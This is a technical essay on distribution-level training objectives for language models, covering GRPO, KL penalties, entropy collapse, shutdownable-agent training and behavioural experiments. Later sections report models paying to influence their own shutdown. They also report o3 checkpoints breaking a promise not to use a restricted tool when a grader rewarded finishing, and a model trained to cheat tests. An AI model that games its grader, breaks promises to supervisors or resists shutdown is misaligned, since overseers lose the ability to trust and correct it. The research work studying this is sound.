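Log p penalizes pass rates near zero so heavily that the model should give each answer as often as it is correct. Under best-of-8 training, it should mix the answers almost evenly, since only one of the eight attempts has to be right. The arcsine objective doesn't reward mixing. If the model gives one answer with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q, the arcsines of √q and √(1 − q) always add up to the same total. One kind of question therefore gains exactly what the other loses, so the model should always give the answer that is right for the more common kind.

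Forecasting is a practical case of prompts that look alike. If a model forecasts many similar events and 70 per cent of them happen, the best report for each is 70 per cent. The negative Brier score, which is minus the squared error, rewards this report because its average gradient with respect to a report r is 2(0.7 − r), which is zero at r = 0.7.

GRPO changes this target because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. All the forecasts in a group concern the same event, so they share one outcome. If the forecasts are close together, the pull on r and the standard deviation are both proportional to the distance between r and the outcome, so the division cancels that distance. Training then pushes r up for 70 per cent of events and down equally strongly for the other 30 per cent, which drives the report towards certainty.

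*AlphaBet* (2026) tested this by training the language model GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division under two scoring rules. The division made the forecasts too extreme and worse by both rules, though the model's top choice was right about as often as without it. GRPO's division doesn't change the ideal answer to a prompt when rewards are right-or-wrong, but it can when they are graded.

### Penalties for drifting from a reference model

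Developers often penalize a model for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the version from before this training, to keep its text fluent and varied. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's answers, where π₀ is the reference model. For one prompt, the objective is

F(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

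where r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r(y) and substituting it into F gives

F(π) = β · log Z − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π\*(y))

The last sum is the KL divergence from π to π\*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so π\* is the only optimum.

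Suppose the reference model gives one right answer with probability 0.08, another with probability 0.02, and wrong answers the rest of the time. If β is 0.25, the optimal probabilities of the two right answers are about 0.69 and 0.17. The pass rate rises from 10 to 86 per cent, but the first right answer is still four times as likely as the second. The maximum of F is β · log Z, which is the entropic risk measure of the reference model's reward with θ = −1/β. A negative θ corresponds to an agent that likes risk.

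The optimum spreads probability over multiple answers, but it can still be found one prompt at a time, because the total penalty is an average over prompts and each prompt's part depends only on the answers to that prompt.

In GRPO, the penalty's effect also depends on where the developer puts it. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies a penalty added after the rewards have been standardized. Each round's optimal policy has the form of π\*, but with reward weights that depend on the previous round's pass rate. The pass rate then follows

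p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) · exp(1/(β · √(p′(1 − p′))))

where p₀ is the reference model's pass rate and p′ is the pass rate from the previous round. Mroueh adds a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, and proves that the limiting pass rate is higher than p₀. With p₀ at 10 per cent and β = 1, it settles at about 45 per cent, compared with 23 per cent when the reward is not standardized. The standard deviation is never more than one half, so dividing by it at least doubles the reward while leaving the penalty unchanged.

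*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains that if the developer subtracts the penalty from the reward before standardizing, GRPO rescales both together. Standardizing also evens out how far the model moves on different prompts. When the penalty is strong, the divergence between the reference model and the optimum is roughly p₀(1 − p₀)/(2β²) with raw rewards, but *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) shows that it is roughly 1/(2β²) with standardized rewards, whatever the pass rate p₀.

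### Rare right answers

If an objective depends only on p, the model's total probability of giving a right answer, its value stays the same however the model divides that probability among the right answers. With a KL penalty added, the optimal policy keeps the right answers in their original proportions, but actual training often favours those that were already common.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) used GRPO to train a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The model was trained on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. GRPO usually raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, but almost never that of the least likely ones. In tests with up to 512 attempts per theorem, the trained model did better than the original with up to 16 attempts, but worse with a large number.

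He and colleagues attribute this to the optimizer rather than to GRPO's objective. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose each answer has an adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. The slope of p with respect to a right answer's score is π(y)(1 − p), so a step up the slope raises the scores of common right answers more. If one right answer has a probability of 0.5 and another 0.01, with the rest spread thinly over many wrong answers, a small step raises p but makes the rarer right answer less likely. Replacing p with its logarithm or arcsine changes the size of the step for that prompt but not its direction.

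Their remedy reduces the reward for a correct proof by up to 25 per cent, depending on how likely the proof is compared with the other attempts in its group. The reward for one answer therefore depends on the model's other answers to the same prompt, but not on its answers to other prompts. During one pass through the training theorems, the original model solved 7,707, ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and the best version with the new reward solved 8,065. That version also had a stronger KL penalty and took two optimization passes over each batch. A stronger KL penalty alone stopped the decline at large numbers of attempts but improved little on the original model.

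*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same narrowing in terms of entropy. Roughly, entropy falls when training rewards already likely tokens (the short pieces of text a model produces) and rises when it rewards unlikely ones. In their experiments with mathematics problems and app-based tasks, GRPO removed nearly 90 per cent of the model's entropy. A model that had lost its entropy on one kind of task learned the other kind poorly.

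Two remedies, REPO and ADAPO, compare the model's current entropy with its starting level and correct any difference. REPO gives less credit to likely tokens and more to unlikely ones, and it doubles this correction when entropy is too low and halves it when entropy is too high. The bank could similarly adjust λ when one group's approvals fall behind. ADAPO adjusts the limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability. In tests, both methods kept entropy steady and scored higher than the algorithms they modified.

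This is the entropy of the next token *given* the prompt and the text so far, so an objective that rewards it is still separable.

Some of the lost entropy came from rounding. Common training software stores the logarithms of token probabilities with only 16 bits, which makes increases in probability look larger than they are. Updates that favour unlikely tokens then reach their limit too early. When Petrenko and colleagues corrected this and switched to a more precise number format, entropy rose rapidly under an algorithm that had previously made it collapse. A narrow range of answers is therefore weak evidence that the objective favours a narrow range.

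### A required share across all texts

An objective can also concern the whole collection of texts that a model produces. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) worked with a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that wrote biographies. Only 7.4 per cent of the biographies were about women. The researchers wanted 50 per cent, a target that a collection of biographies can meet or miss but a single biography cannot.

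They looked for the distribution that met the target while staying as close as possible to the original model in KL divergence. The solution is

P(x) ∝ P₀(x) · exp(λ · φ(x))

where P₀ is the original model and φ(x) is 1 if text x is about a woman and 0 otherwise. Reaching 50 per cent means multiplying the odds of a biography about a woman by 0.926/0.074, or about 12.5, so λ is about 2.53. The formula has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, with λ in place of the reward divided by β. A fixed bonus for each biography about a woman would therefore produce the right share, but only with a KL penalty and only if someone had calculated the bonus from the whole distribution. Without the penalty, the model would write only about women.

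Khalifa and colleagues estimated λ by reweighting samples from the original model, then trained a new model to imitate the target distribution. The share of biographies about women rose to about 36 per cent. In another test they set targets for four professions at once:

| Subject of biography | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
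| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

The formula meets the targets exactly, so the shortfalls come mainly from the difficulty of training a model to follow it.

They also tried using a text's weight under the target distribution as an ordinary reward. In a test that asked for very positive text, the model trained this way produced the same sentence in all 10,000 samples. The single most probable text had the highest reward, so maximizing the average reward concentrated the model's output instead of reproducing the target distribution. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty did little better in that test. Two sentences made up about 80 per cent of its output, although its ideal policy is spread out.

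The biographies were generated without prompts, so the target applied to random variation within a single situation. If the same target were applied across many prompts, the best way to respond to one prompt would depend on the responses to the others, just as an entropy objective makes the best output for one input depend on the outputs for other inputs.

### A reward that depends on earlier episodes

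To produce agents that don't resist being shut down, Elliott Thornley has proposed a training scheme in which the reward depends on what the agent did in earlier episodes. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), he suggests giving an agent preferences only between *trajectories*, or complete runs, of the same length. The agent should pick at random between a short run and a long one, and then do as well as it can in a run of the chosen length.

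Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested this in small grids where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays a series of episodes in the same grid. In episode i, its reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

where λ is 0.9, N is how many times the agent has already chosen this length of run, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. Each repetition of a length lowers the reward.

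Suppose an agent chooses between two lengths in each of two episodes and always collects as much as it can. The first reward is 1. The second is 0.949 if the agent repeats its first length and 1.054 if it switches. An agent that remembered its first choice would always switch, for a total of 2.054. Thornley's scheme therefore prevents the agent from observing or remembering earlier lengths. If it chooses the longer length with probability q each time, it switches with probability 2q(1 − q), which is highest when q is one half. The average total is then 2.001, compared with 1.949 for always choosing the same length.

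This is Wei Dai's copying game with the numbers hidden. Over the whole series, the agent maximizes ordinary expected reward. It randomizes because it can't tell the episodes apart, just as the driver can't tell the exits apart. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of at least two episodes, every optimal policy chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each length.

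*Neutrality* is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, and *usefulness* is the average share of the available coins that it collected. With two lengths, both measures have a maximum of 1. Agents trained with this reward scored 0.99 on neutrality and 0.90 on usefulness, compared with 0.20 and 0.94 for agents trained on coins alone.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to neural networks and a language model, using grids and prompts that had not appeared in training. Two kinds of neural-network agent scored 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality, and scored 11 and 18 per cent higher on usefulness than agents trained with an ordinary reward. The language model scored 0.96 on neutrality and 1.0 on usefulness.

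*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that this measure of usefulness is relative to the length of the run. In one of Cullen and colleagues' examples, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 4 in a long run. Choosing each length half the time earns 3 on average and a perfect usefulness score, although always pressing the button would earn 4.

Outside such grids, an agent rarely controls exactly how long it will run. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, his proposal leads an agent to compare lotteries by the sum

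Σₗ u(X | l)

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of lottery X if the run has length l. The lotteries must give some chance to the same set of lengths, but the probabilities of those lengths don't appear in the sum. The agent therefore has no reason to pay to change them.

This rule violates the independence axiom. Suppose lottery A makes short and long runs equally likely, with a utility of 1 in short runs and 0 in long ones. Lottery B gives a 90 per cent chance of a short run with utility 0 and a 10 per cent chance of a long run with utility 1.1. The sums are 1 for A and 1.1 for B, so the agent prefers B. Suppose each lottery is then mixed half and half with lottery C, which makes short and long runs equally likely and always has utility 0. In the mixture with A, half of the short runs come from A, so the sum is 0.5. In the mixture with B, only a sixth of the long runs come from B, so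 the sum is about 0.18. The agent now prefers the mixture with A.

The agent's underlying preferences are also incomplete, since it still chooses at random between a short run and a long one after the long one improves. This can expose it to money pumps. Thornley's answer is resolute choice. He argues that designers need only care whether an agent can choose this way, not whether philosophers would call that rational.

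A LessWrong account of Cullen and colleagues' research, *Towards shutdownable agents*, adds a test in which language models could pay to influence when they were shut down. Training with the new reward lowered the average probability that they did so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half for both models to 1 per cent for Qwen and almost zero for Llama.

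## Whether trained models behave as if they had such objectives

Thornley's grid agents choose a short run about as often as a long one, so their choices are nearly as varied as possible. This doesn't show that they aim at variety, because an agent with a fixed rule to press the button half the time would behave the same way. The same doubt applies to any language model whose answers form an overall pattern.

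### Selection, fit and pursuit

The claim that a model has a distribution-level objective can mean three things:

- Selection: training favoured this policy because of its whole outcome distribution.
- Fit: the policy's behaviour does well by such an objective.
- Pursuit: the model represents such an objective internally and chooses its outputs to serve it.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) draws much the same distinctions. The *base objective* is the criterion by which training selects a model. The *behavioural objective* is what the model's behaviour appears to optimize, and the *mesa-objective* is the objective, if any, that the model itself uses to search for good outputs. Many systems have no mesa-objective. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle because somebody designed it to, but it doesn't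 search for ways to do so.

Two objectives can also lead to the same behavior throughout training but different behavior afterward. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that learns to head for anything red would do just as well in those mazes, but would fail when the door is blue.

The claim that a model behaves as if it had such an objective is very weak by itself, because the objective can be chosen after the fact to fit the behaviour. For example, a model that answers A 60 per cent of the time minimizes the distance between its share of A answers and 60 per cent, whatever the reason for its answers. The claim becomes informative only if someone states the objective in advance and it correctly predicts behaviour in new cases.

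Training a model to meet an objective over a whole distribution doesn't imply that the model pursues that objective. Khalifa and colleagues set a target for the share of biographies about women across a whole collection, but the model writes each biography without access to the others. A fixed tendency to write about women more often would explain the result.

### Three experiments

An experimenter can test whether a model pursues such an objective by keeping a choice the same and changing only what the model is told about other situations. In the money example, the model would plan whether to take a sure 10 or a sure 13 in Situation 2. One version of the prompt says that Situation 1 pays 10, and the other says that it pays 13. An expected-utility maximizer gives the same answer to both versions, while an agent that maximizes mean minus variance takes 10 in the first and 13 in the second.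 The prompt has to ask for the plan before the model knows which situation it is in. Otherwise an agent that considers only what is still possible will take 13 both times, and the experiment will not detect that the agent cares about spread.

Language models often change their answers when irrelevant wording changes, so the experimenter also needs versions that alter an unimportant detail, such as the name of Situation 1. The model's choice should shift more when the payoffs change than when the name does, and in the direction predicted from the objective.

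In another experiment, the model chooses between option A, option B and a coin flip between them. An expected-utility maximizer may choose the flip if it is indifferent between A and B, but it never strictly prefers the flip to both. To rule out indifference, the experimenter can add a small bonus for choosing A or B directly. An indifferent model should then stop choosing the flip, while a model with an objective like the one Garrabrant's couple has should keep choosing it if the bonus is small enough. A model might also choose the flip because people consider coin tosses fair, so the options should not involve dividing something between people.

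The experimenter can also ask a model how often it would answer A to some question, then measure the distribution directly by asking the question in several hundred separate sessions and counting the answers. If the answers match the stated frequency, the model may just be describing its own habits accurately. If they don't match, the model may aim for that frequency but be unable to produce it, because no session can see the others and each would have to randomize at the right rate on its own.

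### How many answers it takes

A single answer is almost no evidence of how often a model answers A. If the rate is either 50 or 60 per cent, one A is only 1.2 times as likely under the higher rate. Ten answers are not much better evidence. A model with a 50 per cent rate produces six or more As in 38 per cent of samples of ten, and a model with a 60 per cent rate does so in 63 per cent.

Suppose the experimenter accepts a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a true rate of 50 per cent, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rate of 60 per cent. The usual approximation for the number of independent answers is

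n = [ (1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.6 · 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5) ]² ≈ 194

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two chosen error rates. With 194 answers, the experimenter would reject the hypothesis that the true rate of As is 50 per cent if there were at least 111 As or at most 83.

An experiment that changes the background information has to estimate a rate under each version of the prompt, so it needs about twice as many answers per version.

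| Rate to tell apart from 50% | Answers needed if the 50% is a known standard | Answers needed per version if both rates are unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | about 19,600 | about 39,200 |
| 60% | 194 | 388 |
| 70% | 47 | 93 |

These figures assume independent answers. Testing a claim about a model's behaviour over many prompts also requires many prompts. If a model always answers a given prompt the same way, running ten prompts twenty times each gives only ten independent observations.

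### Models that cannot flip a coin

Language models randomize badly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model chose heads in 85.4 per cent of about 200 separate coin flips, about ten standard errors above the 50 per cent expected from a fair coin. The entropy was about 0.60 bits per flip instead of 1. If two copies in Wei Dai's game each chose by flipping a coin this way, they would choose differently only 25 per cent of the time.

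The researchers also asked the model for particular distributions and measured how much more probable its top answer was than the runner-up. The gap below is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities.

| Requested distribution | Gap that would match it | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 30% | 0.85 | 14.75 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.51 | 3.75 |
| 50% each for two of five values | 0 | 9.21 |
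| 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | 0.29 | more than 16 |

A gap of 14.75 means that the answer that should appear 30 per cent of the time would appear about once in 2.5 million attempts under ordinary sampling. Without any instruction about the distribution, the gap in that case was only 6.50, so asking for a 70–30 split made the model more certain. Developers can make sampling more random by raising the temperature, a setting that is normally 1. Producing the five-way distribution would require a temperature of at least 56, but the interface allows no more than 2. In separate tests, researchers told the model not to give the random value it chose most often, and it avoided that value but favoured another.

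The wording of the request also affects the results. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that the bias in four models varied significantly with how the prompt described the distribution. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models gave heads and tails almost equally often in one language and almost always gave the same side in another. When asked for a random whole number from −10 to 10, most models favoured 3, 7 and their negatives. A preference about the overall distribution shouldn't change with the language of the prompt, so learned associations with particular words and numbers are a better fit for these results.

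*Flipping Against All Odds* proposes a remedy based on rejection sampling. A program supplies a candidate result, and the model decides whether to accept it. To get 70 per cent heads from a fair coin, the model should accept every head and three sevenths of the tails. If it accepts 60 per cent of the tails instead, 62.5 per cent of the accepted results are heads. The model still has to randomize when the candidate is tails, but the program supplies some of the randomness.

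Experimenters should therefore test whether a model can randomize before they look for a preference about frequencies. If it can't randomize, they can give it a random number in each session, which it could use to answer A at any rate it chose. If its answers still didn't match its aim, poor randomizing would be a less likely explanation.

### Variety lost without an objective against it

A model that keeps giving the same few proofs behaves as if its objective penalized variety, but He et al. reduced the loss of variety they found without changing the reward.

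They did this by taking more optimization steps on each batch of proofs. GRPO usually limits how far an update can raise an answer's probability, for example to 1.2 times its previous value. Common correct answers reach the limit first, so later steps act on the rarer ones. With two passes over each batch and a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model, the number of training theorems solved rose from 7,860 to 8,008. A third pass gave 8,006. Their reward for unlikely proofs raised the number to 8,023 with a single pass and the same stronger penalty.

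Rare answers matter most when the model has many attempts. If a theorem's only proof has a 1-in-512 chance of appearing, raising that chance by a fifth increases the success rate for one attempt from 0.20 to 0.23 per cent. Over 512 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 63 to 70 per cent. For a proof that already appears half the time, the same relative increase adds 10 percentage points to the success rate for one attempt and practically nothing over 512. A developer who measures only single attempts will therefore hardly notice when a model stops producing rare proofs.

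The optimizer's steps are enough to explain the narrowing of the model's outputs, so the behavior fits an objective over the whole distribution without training having selected for that objective or the model pursuing it. The study by He and colleagues covered theorem proving, so its figures don't measure how much variety models lose in open-ended writing.

### Choices between gambles

The Allais choices are already an experiment that changes only the background, since the two pairs differ only in what tickets 35 to 100 pay. A language model that chooses L2 and L3 has switched because of what those tickets pay.

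The switch has other possible explanations. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies its methods to language models, points out that the pattern does not show which assumption of expected utility has failed. In 1986 the philosopher Isaac Levi explained the Allais choices without giving up independence, by allowing that some options are not comparable. Someone who can't rank L1 against L2 may pick L2 for a secondary reason, without preferring it.

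An experimenter could check this by slightly improving the rejected option and then, separately, the chosen one. If the model was indifferent, either improvement should make it consistently choose the improved option. If it strictly preferred L2, it should still reject L1 after a small improvement to L1 but accept it after a large enough one. If it found the options incomparable, a wide range of improvements would not settle the choice, just as Thornley's agent still picks randomly between a short run and an improved long one.

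Imitation is an even simpler explanation. The Allais problem and the usual human answers appear in many textbooks, so a model may reproduce them without evaluating the lotteries. Changing the story and numbers makes recall less likely, though the model could still have learned the general pattern from human writing.

*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) examines the same concern using the St. Petersburg game. In the standard version, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite, but people offer only modest sums to play. The researchers ask models for a bid and then change the structure of the decision to see whether a model evaluates risk coherently or just gives a humanlike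 number.

Suppose the game ends after five tosses and pays nothing if none lands heads. Its expected payoff is then $5, and with a limit of 20 tosses it is $20. A risk-neutral model should bid $5 for the short game and $20 for the long one. A cautious model's bids may differ by less, but it should bid no more than $5 for the short game and at least as much for the long one. A model that bids $15 for both may have learned what people say about the problem without working out what the game is worth.

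Writing out its reasoning before answering can also change a model's apparent attitude to risk. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which models chose almost completely rationally when they reasoned this way first. When they didn't, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities entirely. The models had the same parameters in both conditions, so the noisy answers are better explained by a failure to do the calculation than by a preference that disappears when the model reasons. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests language models on the four axioms behind expected utility, including independence, and any violations it finds need to be checked for the same failure.

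Researchers can also infer a scoring rule from many choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models chose between investment portfolios. Most could rank nearly every pair, and all respected *stochastic dominance*, meaning they preferred a portfolio if it had at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level and a better chance of reaching some. This is evidence against mean minus variance with a large penalty, which can rank (10, 10) above (10, 13), but not against Buchak's formula, which also satisfies dominance.

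Some failures came from the order of the options. When both portfolios were identical, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 14B nearly always favoured one position, and scored 0.000 and 0.001 on a measure where higher scores mean more even treatment. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836. The models did worst overall on the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the condition that adding a third option should not change the relative odds of choosing the first two. This condition differs from the independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries. A model can violate the condition on irrelevant alternatives just because adding an option changes which position it favours.

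Fitted utilities also don't show why a model's choices vary. Suppose a model picks portfolio A over portfolio B 60 per cent of the time. Under a standard choice model, A is slightly better and the choices of B are noise. But a model whose objective favours a 60–40 mixture would produce the same counts. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter can offer the mixture as an option, or tell the model that earlier sessions chose A too often and see whether it switches to B.

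### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), an experiment by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines whether models pursue a different kind of objective. The researchers test how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its *grader*, the process that scores its output. They call this dependence *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers change the model's beliefs to distinguish them.

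They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one set, the grader prefers some feature f and another authority, such as the developer, prefers its opposite. The other set reverses the two preferences. Both copies then do the same task. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the measure as

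grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite)

The researchers include a second authority because a model that learns only that graders like a certain coding style might infer that users like it too. They use documents instead of a line in the prompt because a capable model may not believe the line or may recognize that it is being tested.

In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but it can't finish its work without that tool. The researchers tested models from two stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, with about 300 samples in each condition.

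| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences about style, such as quotation marks, as training went on. Their preferences between other pairs of authorities changed much less. To check the method, the researchers measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

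This is much better evidence of pursuit than a pattern in ordinary outputs, because the researchers changed the model's belief and its behaviour changed too. Imitation and prompt sensitivity don't easily explain a gap that grows during training and is specific to the grader. But the result may not hold for all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that the effect did not appear in an attempted replication with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

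A model that seeks the highest reward for each answer can treat every prompt separately, so reward-seeking is not itself a distribution-level objective. But the model's behaviour would depend on how it thinks the grader works. If it believed that the grader scored a whole batch of answers for variety, it would have a reason to consider the other answers. It would lose that reason if it came to believe that the grader scored answers one by one.

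The same method could test for a distribution-level objective directly. One copy of a model would learn from documents that other sessions nearly always answer A, and a second copy would learn that they nearly always answer B. If the model's objective were to increase the entropy of all the answers together, each copy should lean towards the answer it had learned was rare, whereas a model that imitates other sessions should lean towards the common one.

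### Which traits training spreads

Training can also make a trait more common without rewarding it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, such as flattery, and let ω be the answer's new probability divided by its old one. Using the old probabilities for all averages, the new average of the trait is E[ωs]. Since ω averages 1, the change is

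E[ωs] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

A trait becomes more common if answers that have it tend to gain probability, for whatever reason. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and 40 per cent of the right answers contain flattery but only 20 per cent of the wrong ones do, so 30 per cent of all answers are flattering. If an update multiplies the probability of right answers by 1.2 and of wrong answers by 0.8, the share of flattering answers rises to 32 per cent, although the reward depended only on correctness.

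The paper's simulations kept the rewards fixed and varied how the trait was distributed across the answers. The reward rose the same way each time, but the trait followed a different course. A developer therefore can't tell from a rising reward which other traits are spreading, and a trait can spread even if training didn't select it for its own sake.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines.

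*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to work out when such pressures should favour reward-seeking. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to win, and the boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. A simple calculation produces such a line. Suppose each of m environments has its own successful trick, which the model uses with probability q in that environment only. Working out what the grader wants also succeeds, in every environment, but the model does so with a much smaller probability ε. Under a plain policy gradient, the push on a successful strategy is proportional to how often the model uses it. One pass through all the environments therefore pushes each trick in proportion to q and the general strategy in proportion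 to mε. At first, the general strategy gains faster if

m > q/ε

If q is 5 per cent and ε is 0.01 per cent, this takes more than 500 environments. If ε is ten times smaller, it takes ten times as many.

A disposition to balance answers across prompts doesn't get this advantage when training scores each prompt separately. Suppose A and B are both right answers to every prompt. A model that always says A and a model that says each half the time earn the same reward, so balance doesn't covary with reward and spreads only if it accompanies something else that raises reward. GRPO's arcsine objective doesn't change this, because it also applies to one prompt at a time.

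Developers could reward balance by giving a bonus to whichever answer is currently rare, as Hazan and colleagues do for rarely visited states. This would select the model by a distribution-level criterion, but the model might learn only to say B more often. To favour a model that responds to the distribution, developers would have to include the current counts in each prompt and vary them so that B is rarer in some prompts and A in others. Even then, the model could learn the simple rule "give the answer with the lower count", much as Hubinger and colleagues' agent could learn to look for red. Developers could test whether it had learned anything more general by replacing the counts with a written description of the other sessions, or by adding a third possible answer.
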